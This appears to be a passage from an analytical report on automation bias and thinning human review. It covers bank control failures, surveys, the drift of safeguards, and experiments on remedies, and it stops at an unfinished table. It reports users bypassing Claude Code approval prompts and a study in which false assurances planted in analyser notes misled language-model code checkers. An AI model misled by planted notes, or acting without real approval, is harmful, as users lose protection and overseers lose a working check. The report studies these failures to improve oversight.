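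The trader did check the size, but relied on a field that showed the wrong value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. The field normally showed the basket's value, but its price data was unavailable that morning, so the software used a default price of minus 1 and displayed –58,000,000. The trader expected that number and clicked "Execute", although other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. This was an error of commission much like those of Skitka's students, who followed wrong instructions with the correct reading in front of them.

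The order system had hard limits, which cancelled an order whatever the trader did, and soft limits, which produced a warning that the trader could override. The basket set off 711 warnings, all in one pop-up box that showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling through the list.

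The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, says that 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. Both regulators criticise the design for letting traders click through the warnings so easily. But making the trader scroll through the list might not have helped much. The only warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and it said that the software couldn't find the total because of the missing data.

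Most of the other warnings were that the order for a single stock exceeded $50 million, or 30 per cent of the stock's usual daily trading. The trader had meant to sell an average of about $166,000 of each stock, so reading one of these lines carefully should have revealed the mistake. A second box then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

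Habit is a likely reason. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that people often got the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, internal auditors looking at other desks found that nobody monitored whether European traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks in this system. But neither regulator reports how many earlier warnings were false, so we can't tell how much habit contributed to the trader's behaviour in the larger incident.

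### Which of Citigroup's limits worked

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

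Two hard blocks worked as intended. One cancelled any order above $2 billion for a single stock, and the other cancelled any order above 200 million shares. The remaining orders were each below both limits, and no hard block applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. It would have cancelled the entire basket, but the company hadn't extended it to London.

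The trading system sold the shares in small portions scheduled across the day, which gave people some time to react. It could also suspend sales of a stock if the price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold for this from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. At 15 per cent, the system suspended only eight orders.

Two teams were supposed to monitor the orders. The first was on leave, so another desk was covering for it. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders and didn't pass any of them on. When European share prices fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and read news reports to find out why, although the evidence was in their own alerts. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. It sent an email about the rest 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled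 the basket.

The trader was the first to find the mistake, almost by chance. At 09:07, 11 minutes after the pop-up, the trader opened a separate risk system to make sure that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system showed the desk $800 million short, and growing quickly shorter, when it should have held about $1.1 billion of shares. This check worked because it used information from outside the order screen. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader managed to cancel the order at 09:10, and the error cost the bank $48 million.

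Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on London baskets, cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5 per cent. It also added a hard block on orders above 95 per cent of a stock's usual daily trading. These changes would stop another $444 billion basket, but a smaller error could still get past the value limits. If a trader entered 60 times the intended amount, the basket would be worth about $3.5 billion and the average order about $10 million. The block based on daily trading might catch some of those orders, but stopping the rest would depend on someone reading the warnings. Much lower limits could block the desk's genuine trades, some of which exceed $1 billion.

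The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. An independent reviewer later found that the company had tested its trading systems one at a time, without following an order from one system to the next. An end-to-end test might have shown what happened when the price data was missing.

### Changed limits and a silent control

The Prudential Regulation Authority describes two earlier failures at Citigroup in which safeguards had changed. One involved CitiQuote, which automatically quotes clients prices for products linked to shares. A limit on the size of each trade was meant to contain errors, and a risk committee had to approve any change to it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the limit about 985 times without asking the committee, because they didn't know they had to. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so most of them probably didn't raise the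 risk, and the regulator doesn't report a loss. But the committee was the human check on these changes, and for over a year it didn't review them.

The other failure began in January 2021, when Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check that another system already performed. A software bug also switched off a control meant to catch duplicate orders. In May, a client's order for one stock turned into more than a million orders, sent to an exchange at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing unusual because the control that should have notified them wasn't running. The exchange noticed the problem, and Citigroup stopped the orders 18 minutes later and corrected the fault within two days.

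### Starling Bank's empty alert queue

Starling, a UK app-based bank, went much longer without noticing that a control was producing no alerts. UK banks must not provide services to people on the government's financial sanctions list. Starling used software to compare its customers with the list, and its financial-crime staff reviewed any matches. In January 2023, the bank discovered that the software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months.

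The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling attributes this to a setting that had been wrong since July 2017. The software compared customers only with listed people who were UK citizens or residents. When the problem was discovered, that was 39 of the 3,088 people on the list.

Staff could review only what the software flagged. An empty queue can mean that a bank has no sanctioned customers or that its screening system is broken. The FCA doesn't quote anyone at Starling as saying that the lack of alerts meant it had no sanctioned customers, but the bank rated its sanctions risk as low. It also kept no figures on the number of alerts, so it had no easy way to see that there were far too few.

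Such figures would probably have exposed the fault quickly. When Starling corrected the setting and screened its 3.5 million active customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. Most were presumably false positives, such as people who share a name with someone on the sanctions list. Even a bank with no sanctioned customers should therefore get alerts regularly, so seven months without one was strong evidence of a fault.

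Starling could also have tested the screening by entering the details of a listed person. The comparison left out 3,049 of the 3,088 people, so a test with a randomly chosen name would have revealed the fault about 99 per cent of the time. The bank had no formal method for testing the screening, at installation or afterwards, and no record that anyone had tested it.

In March 2021, the FCA wrote to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against people with known links to the UK, contrary to its own policy, and had given little reason for accepting the risk. The bank corrected the setting in February 2023, almost two years later. Since the regulator had already described the gap, misplaced trust in an empty queue can't fully explain the failure.

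The harm is harder to establish. At least one sanctioned person opened an account with Starling between December 2019 and November 2023. The bank later reviewed almost 4 million past payments and reported potential sanctions breaches to the authorities, but the notice doesn't record how many the authorities confirmed.

A separate failure contributed to the fine of about £29 million. In September 2021, Starling agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls against money laundering, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. A consultancy that Starling hired found that nobody had told the engineers responsible for changing the systems about this restriction. More careful engineering would not have been enough, because the engineers didn't know what the software was supposed to prevent.

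An FCA director called Starling's sanctions screening "shockingly lax", and the bank replied that it "fully accepts the findings", according to MoneyAge's *Starling Bank fined £29m by FCA for customer screening failings*. Starling now screens customers daily instead of every 14 days, monitors the number of alerts, and tests the settings regularly. Outside testers judged its customer screening effective in November 2023 and its payment screening effective in March 2024.

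### What bankers say about AI in 2026

Banks now use AI in lending, debt collection and fraud detection, where staff could come to trust it too much. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products to banks, asked US banking professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to the safe use of AI. About 34 per cent chose automation bias, the most common answer, and 27 per cent chose badly aligned incentives.

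The survey had 230 respondents, but these percentages match 78 and 62 people out of 228, so two people probably skipped the question. Even if the respondents were a random sample of US bankers, a gap of 16 people could easily be due to chance. Automation bias came first only among human factors. In a separate question about the greatest obstacle to expanding AI safely, the most common answer was model governance and validation, at 36 per cent (Wolters Kluwer, *AI Risk and Governance Index*, 2026), but automation bias wasn't one of the four options.

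Many respondents were senior, and their concern is worth taking seriously, but a survey of worries can't measure how often bank staff accept wrong outputs.

American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* overstates another of the survey's results in its headline. Asked where their bank was least prepared, 38 per cent of respondents chose reporting an AI failure to regulators and 34 per cent chose procedures for shutting a model down. A bank can have a kill switch and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations. Weak shutdown procedures are still a practical concern, since Knight Capital's staff could see that something was wrong but had no guidance on when to disconnect the router.

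No official finding yet seems to link a large financial loss to unreviewed generative AI output. This is only weak evidence that such losses haven't happened. The SEC took 14 months to publish its findings on Knight Capital, and UK regulators took two years to publish theirs on Citigroup, so an investigation into a loss in late 2025 might still be under way. A bank that isn't ready to report an AI failure may also record the loss as an ordinary staff error, particularly if an employee approved the output.

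## Why do organisations let checking thin out?

When a bank records an AI failure as a staff error, it loses the evidence that would justify paying for better checks. Other organisations lose this evidence in similar ways. They can also see the savings from less review much more easily than the errors that follow.

### Savings now, losses later

Cutting reviewers can look profitable even when it loses money, because the company may not trace missed frauds back to the review. Suppose ten reviewers at the payments company each cost £200 a day and check 400 recommendations. The software has wrongly marked 40 frauds "release" among the 4,000 recommendations. A manager halves the team, which saves £1,000 a day. The remaining reviewers have 36 seconds per payment, and the detection rate falls from 60 per cent to 40. They miss eight more frauds a day at £500 each, or £4,000. Customers may take weeks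 to report a fraud, so suppose the company traces only one in five of these back to the review and records the rest as ordinary fraud losses. Its figures then show a saving of £1,000 a day against a cost of £800, although the cut actually loses £3,000 a day.

Few companies keep the records that would correct this. BSI, the British standards body, found that 32 per cent of business leaders said their organisation had a process for logging problems with AI tools, and 29 per cent said it had one for managing AI incidents.

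Managers also see checking as a source of delay. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* reports an IBM survey in which 77 per cent of 100 senior AI leaders in the UK said that risk, governance and compliance processes slowed AI down. Almost 80 per cent also said their organisation had areas where human oversight was non-negotiable, so leaders can find that checks slow AI down and still keep them. In a survey by the software company Confluent, 59 per cent of UK leaders said their colleagues' use of AI had raised the expectation of fast decisions, and 62 per cent said they didn't have enough time to analyse data before a decision was due (ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*).

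Incentives explain Robodebt and the insurers' denials better than they explain Knight Capital's failure. In the first two cases other people paid for the errors, but Knight Capital paid for its own, and the second check it skipped would have cost very little. Saving money is a poor explanation for skipping that check, unless managers had no idea how much was at risk.

### Targets for using AI

Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to unnamed sources cited in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The link between this target and Amazon's outages is only alleged. An engineer could meet the target by asking one question a week and checking the answer carefully.

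In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) reports that a manager at Meta told him performance reviews there now consider how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) each engineer uses. An engineer with little impact and low use looks like a poor performer, though high use isn't good or bad in itself. Orosz argues that such incentives naturally lead to overuse. The Meta example is one unnamed manager's account, and heavy use doesn't necessarily mean weak checking.

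At Uber, developers who use AI agents at least 20 days a month submit 52 per cent more code changes than those who use AI less. Orosz points out that this figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes. A manager who sees only that figure has no reason to slow anyone down for a more careful review.

Pressure to use AI can also increase checking. Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, quotes an Amazon developer who says her job is now mostly fixing what AI breaks. Help Net Security's *The AI oversight paradox* reports that most workers say they spend more time checking, editing and updating AI-assisted work. But total checking time can rise while the time spent on each output falls. If AI doubles the number of code changes and reviewers spend 50 per cent more time in total, each change gets a quarter less time.

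The evidence on job cuts is thinner. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's retail outages came after the company had spent years using AI to raise efficiency and reduce headcount, but that doesn't show that more staff would have caught the errors. A shortage of experienced staff at HMRC more clearly weakened its Child Benefit checks, but the National Audit Office didn't attribute the shortage to AI or job cuts.

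### When people approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. The company suspects that many users click through them by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users are checking carefully. Suppose ten of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A user who rejects all ten, along with 20 harmless ones she isn't sure about, approves 97 per cent. A user who rejects 30 at random also approves 97 per cent, but stops on average only 0.3 of the dangerous ones. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

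Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely than at routine commands. That may be true, but the two rejection rates are hard to compare. A user might reject a safe plan because she wants the program to work differently, but she seldom has a reason to reject a routine command.

Anthropic also measured detection directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent of those that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

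The decline fits the idea that repetition makes approval routine, but repetition within the session can't be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, because about 83 per cent did so even early on. They may have brought the habit with them, failed to understand the command, or cared less because none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. Developers working on their own projects might do considerably better. Anthropic has an interest in finding that people catch few dangerous commands, since it uses the study to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check.

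Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of those who run Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and Anthropic says many of these rules allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. If a company requires approval for every routine command, its users may therefore also bypass approval for the commands that most need it.

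### Who takes the blame

An approval step that catches few errors still puts a person's name on the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people then blame the nearest human for a failure that person could do little to prevent. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

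One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

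Elish traces part of this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. She says the crew should have had enough time and knowledge to recover, and doesn't claim they were blameless.

Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents and how the press covered them, so we can't infer from it how often crumple zones occur. In her counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, by which time the manufacturer was already officially at fault. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

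A company that can blame its reviewers has less reason to give them more time or better information. Blame could plausibly weaken checking in this way, though Elish doesn't test it. She accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. Under the effort rule, the threat of blame gives reviewers more reason to check by raising *L*, their own loss from a missed error. But it doesn't raise *q*, the chance that a check would find the error, which was probably low for the Amazon engineer with the outdated wiki.

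Calling a failure "user error" can hide a design fault even when nobody names the user. Amazon used the phrase for the Cost Explorer interruption, although permissions are part of how a company sets up its systems. Orosz defends holding the engineer responsible. He writes that if he deletes two lines of code and a server crashes, the text editor isn't at fault. But a text editor doesn't propose deletions, and Orosz concedes that AI agents can cause havoc in ways developers don't expect.

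### How shortcuts become normal

Checking can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes three limits on work, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Staff constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. They tend to keep the ones that save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money. Both pressures push the work away from the first two limits and towards the third.

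Each person involved may see only a small part of this. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each tried to save money, and none could easily see how their decisions combined. At the payments company, a reviewer might stop opening the payment history because an auditor samples her work. The auditor might then cut his sample because the reviewers have a good record.

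A lack of accidents seems to confirm that a shortcut is safe. If a shortcut has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious loss on any working day, about 78 of every 100 teams that adopt it will get through a year of 250 working days without such a loss.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and called it the "normalization of deviance". On earlier flights, NASA had found damage to the O-rings, which sealed joints in the rocket boosters. Engineers fixed the problem each time and the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to accept the risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan's chapter *System Effects* adds that many parts had anomalies on every mission, so the seal damage looked like a warning only in hindsight. The engineers investigated each problem rather than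 cutting corners to save effort, but they drew too much comfort from the flights that followed.

CrowdStrike was similarly reassured by its earlier releases, and Citigroup's outdated price threshold also looks like drift. But drift doesn't explain Robodebt, where ministers and officials chose the faulty formula from the start.

Drift is also easy to find with hindsight. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, which applies the idea to healthcare, observes that people seem always to find early warning signs after a major accident. They might find similar signs in many organisations that never have a major accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent, but not how often real organisations behave that way. Not every departure from procedure is dangerous. Rasmussen notes that nobody follows rules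 to the letter in practice, and that civil servants can strike by doing so.

### What business leaders say about their own checking

Many managers say AI has already misled them, which makes thin checking harder to explain than when nothing seems to go wrong. In a 2026 survey by the market-research company GWI, 56 per cent of UK business leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading (ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). Eighty-four per cent had seen at least one negative consequence of inaccurate AI output in their business. Only 29 per cent said they verified outputs "most of the time", while 31 per cent checked only occasionally and 36 per cent cross-checked with a different AI tool.

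These last three figures add up to 96 per cent, so they may be alternative answers to one question. If so, the 29 per cent figure could understate regular checking, because some of the leaders who use a second AI tool may also check often. ITPro doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions. It also calls the 26 per cent who reported financial losses "more than half", so either the number or the description is wrong.

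The 56 per cent is a share of leaders, not an error rate, so a leader with one bad decision in 200 counts the same as a leader with 50. The survey also didn't compare these decisions with ones based on human advice. GWI sells survey data, and its chief executive recommends "representative evidence from real people" as the remedy.

Other surveys report very different rates of checking. AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* reports that 79 per cent of AI users always or often verify the output. In a survey of 2,000 UK workers for the training company O'Reilly, only 24 per cent verified AI answers before acting on them, according to TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*. The respondents had different jobs, and some may count a quick read as verification. None of these surveys tested whether respondents would catch an error.

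GWI also asked leaders who is responsible when a decision informed by AI goes wrong. Thirty-four per cent said responsibility was shared, 23 per cent named the organisation, 22 per cent the AI provider and 20 per cent the employee who used the output. These answers don't suggest that employers routinely plan to blame the employee, although they may respond differently after a real failure. Sharing responsibility can also leave nobody assigned to improve the check.

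### What went wrong in the main cases

The table below classifies each case by its main fault. Either the reviewer did not pay enough attention, the reviewer lacked the time, information or authority to check properly, or the check had been removed or never existed. These classifications are judgements, and several cases involve more than one fault.

Removal of a check is the most common fault in the table, but it may not be the most common in everyday work. A missing check can harm thousands of people in the same way and lead to an inquiry, while one reviewer's lapses are scattered across many cases and may never be noticed.

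| Sector | Case | What people trusted | Check that failed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and IT | Meta | An AI agent's technical advice | The engineer's approval before the agent posted it | Removal, though the employee who followed the advice may also have failed to test it |
| Security and IT | Amazon retail | AI advice based on an outdated wiki | The engineer's own judgement | Probably capacity |
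| Security and IT | AWS Cost Explorer | An AI agent with broad permissions | Approval of the agent's changes | Removal, if press reports are right |
| Security and IT | CrowdStrike | A conventional validator and earlier successful releases | A trial on real machines before full release | Removal |
| Security and IT | 3CX | Clean antivirus scans | Investigation of the security alerts | Attention |
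| Health | TruDi sinus surgery system | The instrument position on the screen | The surgeon's comparison with the endoscope view | Not established, and the companies deny fault |
| Health | Ontario AI scribes | Notes written by language models | The doctor's reading of the note | Not established, because the audit tested notes before any doctor's review |
| Health | Cigna | PxDx, probably fixed rules | A doctor's review of each claim | Capacity, according to press reports |
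| Health | UnitedHealth | nH Predict's estimate of the length of care | Staff's freedom to depart from the estimate | Capacity, as alleged in a lawsuit that UnitedHealth disputes |
| Benefits | Michigan | Fraud findings from fixed rules | An investigator's review | Removal in most cases |
| Benefits | Robodebt | Averaged income, calculated by fixed rules | An official's investigation of each mismatch | Removal |
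| Benefits | Child Benefit | Travel records | The employment check before suspension | Removal |
| Finance | Knight Capital | A conventional order router | A second check of the installation, and a firm-wide limit | Removal |
| Finance | Citigroup | One wrong value on a conventional order screen | The trader's reading of the warnings | Attention, made worse by the screen's design |
| Finance | Starling | Conventional screening software that raised no alerts | Tests of the screening | Removal |

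## Which remedies have been tested, and did they work?

In most of those cases there was no check, but most experiments on remedies study people who are already checking. Researchers have tried warning them about doubtful outputs, making them decide before they see the AI's answer, explaining the answer, training them, and having a second AI check the first. A large trial in breast screening tested how to reduce the work people do without missing more cancers.

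A remedy can help people catch more AI errors simply by making them reject more outputs, right or wrong, so its effect on correct outputs matters as much as its effect on wrong ones.

### Warning cues

Qazi and colleagues tested warnings in their second Lahore trial, reported in a June 2026 preprint. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained a deliberate, clinically serious error. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour.

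Three language models produced the rating. The trial's registration names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, so one rater was the model that had supplied the advice. Each gave its confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100 per cent.
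- Green meant that it was 100 per cent.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the first Lahore trial, doctors given errors in half the cases scored 14 points lower, so the cues may have recovered about half of a similar loss. The comparison is rough because the doctors and the model were different. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The average can't confirm this, because the cues might also have encouraged doctors to accept correct advice. It also can't show which of the two cues helped.

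The rating can be wrong, and averaging makes some mistakes likely. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 per cent. If two models give a wrong diagnosis 100 per cent confidence and a third gives it 75 per cent, the average is about 92 per cent and the light is orange, so the third model's lower figure has almost no effect on what the doctor sees.

A wrong rating does most harm if doctors relax when the light isn't red. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a doctor without any rating catches 40 of them. With the rating, she catches 70 per cent of the errors marked red but only 10 per cent of the others:

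| Errors the rating marks red | Caught among those | Caught among the others | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 | 2 | 58 |
| 50 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| 30 | 21 | 7 | 28 |

In this example, the rating has to mark half the errors red before it helps. Red lights on correct advice can also do harm, because she may abandon a diagnosis that was right.

The trial's errors may have been unusually easy to rate, because the researchers inserted them rather than using mistakes GPT-5.1 had made itself, and a model is probably more confident in its own mistakes. However, the cues take almost none of a doctor's time, and a hospital would mainly pay for three extra model runs per recommendation.

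### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already reached her own answer can compare it with the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested answering first and two other ways of making people think first. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

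Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, or waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers pooled these last three designs:

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that made people think first |
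|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants using the designs found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for those who saw its suggestion at once, so the designs probably reduced the benefit of good advice.

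Participants also had to choose a replacement ingredient. When the researchers counted that choice as part of the answer, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which could easily be chance. They found no significant differences among the three designs, so the experiment is better evidence for making people pause than for making them decide first.

Users disliked these designs somewhat, but less than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants rated them as more complex. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, they gave an average rating of 3.62 on a five-point scale, against 3.78 for the simpler designs, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses its review screen by staff preference could therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

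Only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly on the whole answer, although the other participants also got better at spotting the ingredient.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output has also been tested with professionals in breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than two radiologists alone. The AI cannot influence the radiologists' initial readings, but it saves them no reading time. The payments reviewer would also save no time, because deciding first means fully checking all 400 payments.

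### Explanations

Early experiments often found that explanations didn't serve their purpose of helping reviewers notice bad reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom assess the content of each explanation, and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent and follow the AI more.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's explanation. If checking it takes as long as doing the task, they may as well skip the check. Checking an explanation of an answer about a passage of text, for example, can take as much effort as reading the passage. In the effort rule, such an explanation does not change *c*, the effort a check takes.

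Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. Participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Explanations made no difference for easy mazes. For harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who were given explanations accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

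"Unusual pattern" is a poor explanation for the payments reviewer because she has to open the history to check it. She can confirm "Bank details changed yesterday" in a few seconds when the change record is beside it.

Mazes are a favourable test of explanations, however, because anyone can trace a route and be certain that it works, whereas a doctor can't verify a diagnosis that way. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When clinicians also saw explanations, their accuracy still fell by about nine points.

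*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports more favourable results. Physicians who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were about 12 points more accurate than those without AI. A standard answer added five points and a list of possible diagnoses added 2.5, but neither result was clearly different from having no help. The reasoning may have helped physicians notice the model's errors. It may also have persuaded them to accept more of its answers, which raises accuracy whenever the model is right more often than they are. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn about this ambiguity, and resolving it requires separate results for cases where the model's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

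### Training

Wrong advice still misled the trained doctors in the first Lahore trial. The second trial required at least ten hours of training in both groups, so the gain from its cues was in addition to any benefit from the training. Neither trial had an untrained group, so we can't tell from them how many errors training prevents.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they are also trained in AI literacy. That could be because trained doctors write better prompts, which is a different skill from spotting a wrong answer.

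Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of doctors' own diagnostic errors in which measures at the moment of decision, such as checklists and pauses, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors in reasoning. Sánchez adds that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do, and that measures aimed only at bias have had inconsistent benefits. A course on automation bias can make doctors more suspicious without giving them the medical knowledge they need to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

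Training takes far more staff time than a traffic-light indicator. A 20-hour course for 500 doctors uses 10,000 working hours, and new staff need the course too.

### A second AI as checker

More than a third of the business leaders in the GWI survey said they checked one AI tool's output with another. How much this helps depends on whether the two tools make the same mistakes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the second AI catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct outputs. It catches 160 errors and misses 40. If half the errors come from an outdated document that both tools use, and the second AI catches only 20 per cent of those, it catches 100 errors and misses 100. In both cases, someone also has to review the 490 correct outputs that it wrongly flagged.

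A checker can also go wrong by trusting another tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, a study from October, had language models look for security flaws in functions (short sections of a program) written in C and C++. The models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Each function came with notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Liu and Gao made some of the notes false in one of two ways:

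- A false assurance claimed that a flawed function contained the safety check it lacked.
- A false alarm claimed that a repaired function lacked a check it contained.

The models could have found both kinds of error by reading the code. One DeepSeek model recognised 75 per cent of the flawed functions with true notes and 64 per cent with false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67 to 79 per cent, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Liu and Gao then set their hypothesis before testing seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the seven.

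This matches Microsoft's phishing trial, where wrong all-clears misled analysts more than false alarms did. A checker has less reason to keep looking after an all-clear than after an alarm. The DeepSeek model was able to check each note when the researchers specifically asked it to, refuting 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms.

Changing the instructions to word the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64 to 82 per cent in the first set of functions, but only from 38 to 45 per cent on new functions, which could be chance. A separate verification step worked better. The model checked every note against the code in one call, then judged the function in a second call that included which notes had been refuted. In a test on unseen functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, without reducing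 it when the notes were true. An Alibaba model's detection rose from 78 to 84 per cent, which wasn't statistically significant. The extra step doubles the number of calls.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports a similar result in simulated consultations. When patients gave biased accounts of their illness, changing the model's instructions helped little, but pairing a conversational model with a reasoning model restored most of the lost accuracy. Both results favour a separate check over a reminder to be careful, provided the checker has something reliable to check against. A checker reviewing code can use the code itself, but a second model given only the first one's summary of a payment has no comparable reference.

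### Deciding which cases need a person

Having a person work with an AI can also make decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to gain when people alone outperformed the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

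Buçinca and colleagues note that people with AI usually perform better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. A company therefore can't assume that a human reviewer improves every decision, and it needs to know where review is worth the reviewer's time.

The MASAI trial tested one remedy in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings.

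The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Reading work fell by 44 per cent. If we ignore consensus meetings, that means about 12 mammograms in every 100 had a second reader. Sánchez gives the final results:

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
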